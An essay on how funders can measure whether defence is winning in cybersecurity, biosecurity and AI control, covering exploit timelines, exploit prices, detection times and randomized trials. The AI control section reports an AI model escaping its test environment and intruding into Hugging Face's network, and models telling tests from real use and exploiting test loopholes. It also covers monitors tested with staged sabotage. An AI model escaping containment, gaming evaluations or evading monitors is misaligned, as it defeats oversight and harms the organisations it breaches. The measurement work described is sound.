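Cybersecurity has plenty of statistics, but they are hard to interpret. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, says that nobody could measure progress across the whole field partly because decision-makers had not set a clear goal. For a funder who wants the balance to favour defenders, an obvious goal is for them to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Ezra and Zhang collect Mandiant's figures for how long attackers take:

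| Period | Average time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–21 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

A negative time to exploitation means that attackers, on average, exploited the flaws before anyone disclosed them. In Verizon's study, defenders took a median of 43 days to patch. Healey's 2026 article reports a much wider gap, with the time to exploitation falling from ten months to three hours in five years while organisations take an average of 243 days to patch. The size of the gap depends on which flaws and organisations analysts count.

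The average time from disclosure to exploitation can also fall because defenders are improving. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws a year, each 30 days after disclosure. Defenders then start patching within a week, so attackers have to find flaws that nobody has disclosed. They find four and exploit each one ten days before disclosure. The average has fallen from 30 days to −10, but the number of exploited flaws has also fallen by more than half. Healey and Jain list greater use of undisclosed flaws, and higher prices for them, among the signs that defenders are doing well.

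This hopeful explanation doesn't fit 2026 very well. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Greig reports that Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers rapidly exploiting serious flaws rather than to a surge in undisclosed ones. A more useful measure would be the share of vulnerable computers still unpatched when the first attack arrives, because it would show directly how many users the patch had reached in time.

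The price of an exploit should rise as software becomes harder to break. In 2019, the broker Zerodium, which bought exploits to resell, offered up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit and $2 million for an iPhone one. It cut its offer for a less powerful iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million because the market was "flooded", according to 9to5Mac (2019). ForkLog reports that the rival broker Crowdfense now offers up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android ones.

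Higher exploit prices don't necessarily mean better defences, though. SecurityWeek reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) notes that brokers' published prices are only offers. It gives $900,000 as the price in one better-documented sale, of an exploit for the phone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California.

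AI could even make the price of an exploit fall as defenders get stronger. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), a security firm's view of the exploit market, argues that an exploit for heavily examined software may not last long, because an AI model could find the same flaw at any time. If a buyer pays $7 million for an exploit that should last 14 months, access costs $500,000 a month. If defenders cut its expected life to seven months, the same monthly rate gives a price of $3.5 million. The cost per month of access is therefore a better measure than the price. Neither is much of a guide to ordinary criminals, who can use known flaws for free.

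A funder should also look at how quickly defenders notice intruders and how much harm attacks do. The median time before victims learned of an intruder fell from over 400 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024, then rose to 14 in 2025. Much of the long-term fall may come from ransomware gangs, which announce themselves when they demand payment, although Healey and Jain say the time fell even after allowing for this. Espionage still went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in 2025. That year, organisations detected 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43%.

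Harm has grown even as some of these indicators improved. Healey and Jain report that the median loss per incident is about 15 times what it was in 2008. That doesn't prove defenders got worse, because businesses now depend on computers for far more of their work. A period with little harm would also be hard to interpret. Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working* suggests that Russia's limited success with some cyber operations may have reflected its own weaknesses as well as better defences.

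### Signs of a shift in biosecurity and AI control

Deliberate pandemics are too rare to judge biological defences by counting attacks. Health agencies can instead measure how quickly they detect natural outbreaks. Common targets are to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, report it within one day and complete the first response within another seven days. Bochner and colleagues (2023) reviewed 41 events in five countries and found that authorities detected just over half within seven days but met all three targets for about a quarter.

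These figures may overstate how well countries would do against an engineered pathogen. Doctors can recognise cholera by its symptoms, but a new virus might spread for weeks before anyone seems unusually ill. Unannounced drills with harmless genetic material would better test how quickly countries detect such a virus. The results should include how many people would have been infected by the time of detection, because a week's delay matters much more when cases double every two days than when they double every two weeks.

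The time from identifying a pathogen to authorising a vaccine is easier to compare. For Covid it was 326 days, and CEPI's target is 100. But the Covid figure comes from a single virus whose relatives scientists had already studied, and it leaves out how long most people waited for a dose. For DNA screening, inspectors could secretly place harmless test orders with many suppliers and count how many go through. This would reveal weak software as well as suppliers that don't screen at all, which testing the software alone would miss.

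In AI control, a company can measure how long it takes to notice harmful behaviour. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes, while Anthropic took seven months to find one of its four incidents. In another case, an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* says Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with help from its own AI agents. These times leave out incidents that nobody has noticed.

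Companies could estimate how many incidents they miss by having two systems search the same records independently. Suppose one finds 40 real incidents and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The second system found 20 of the first system's 40, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which puts the total at around 100. Together the systems found 70, so they missed about 30. If both tend to miss the same incidents, the true total is higher.

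Independent safety tests measure what a model can do and whether it tries to cause harm. Their results are becoming harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A better score therefore may not mean a safer model. Even an accurate finding that a model is harmless may reflect that it is too weak to do damage, as METR concluded about Anthropic's models.

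### What would have happened without the money

A measured improvement in defence doesn't show that funding caused it. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance with predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out. If the comparison holds, more attacks lead people to buy more protection without donors' help, just as high oil prices led companies to look for more oil. This seems plausible for businesses that ransomware gangs attack every week. The comparison is less reassuring for an engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system, because the first disaster could come before many people have a reason to buy protection.

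Ezra and Zhang point out that even before AI agents existed, attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders patched them, so the trend alone is poor evidence that AI agents tipped the balance. A funder should be equally careful about taking credit for improvements that began before its programme.

Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, similarly asks for measures that separate the effects of US cyber deterrence policy from those of other causes. Funders can do this more easily when they can't help everyone at once. Suppose 600 water utilities qualify for a programme that can take 300 a year. The funder could draw lots to decide who goes first. If patching time falls from 60 days to 30 in the first group and from 60 to 45 among those still waiting, the programme probably accounts for 15 days of the first group's 30-day improvement.

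A lottery among utilities could still miss displacement, because attackers can turn to victims in another industry or country. The funder could instead use a lottery to choose 20 of 40 similar software projects, pay for extra maintainers at those 20, and count the flaws attackers exploit in each group and in competing products. But attackers exploit so few flaws in most projects that the funder might need several years of data. It would learn more quickly from how long maintainers take to release a patch and how long users take to install it.

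Biosecurity funders can randomly choose which hospitals or laboratories get a tool first, then compare their drill results with those of the ones still waiting. Too few companies build the most advanced AI to randomize among them, but a single company could stage hundreds of harmless sabotage attempts and randomly assign each one to the old or new monitoring system. This would show how much the new system helps against staged attempts, but a model actually evading detection might behave differently.

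Measurement costs little compared with the defences themselves. Healey and Jain estimate that the world spends less than 0.01% as much on measuring the success of its cybersecurity as it does on security itself. World cybersecurity spending is about $240 billion a year, so measurement gets less than $24 million, which is less than DARPA offered in prizes for a single competition.
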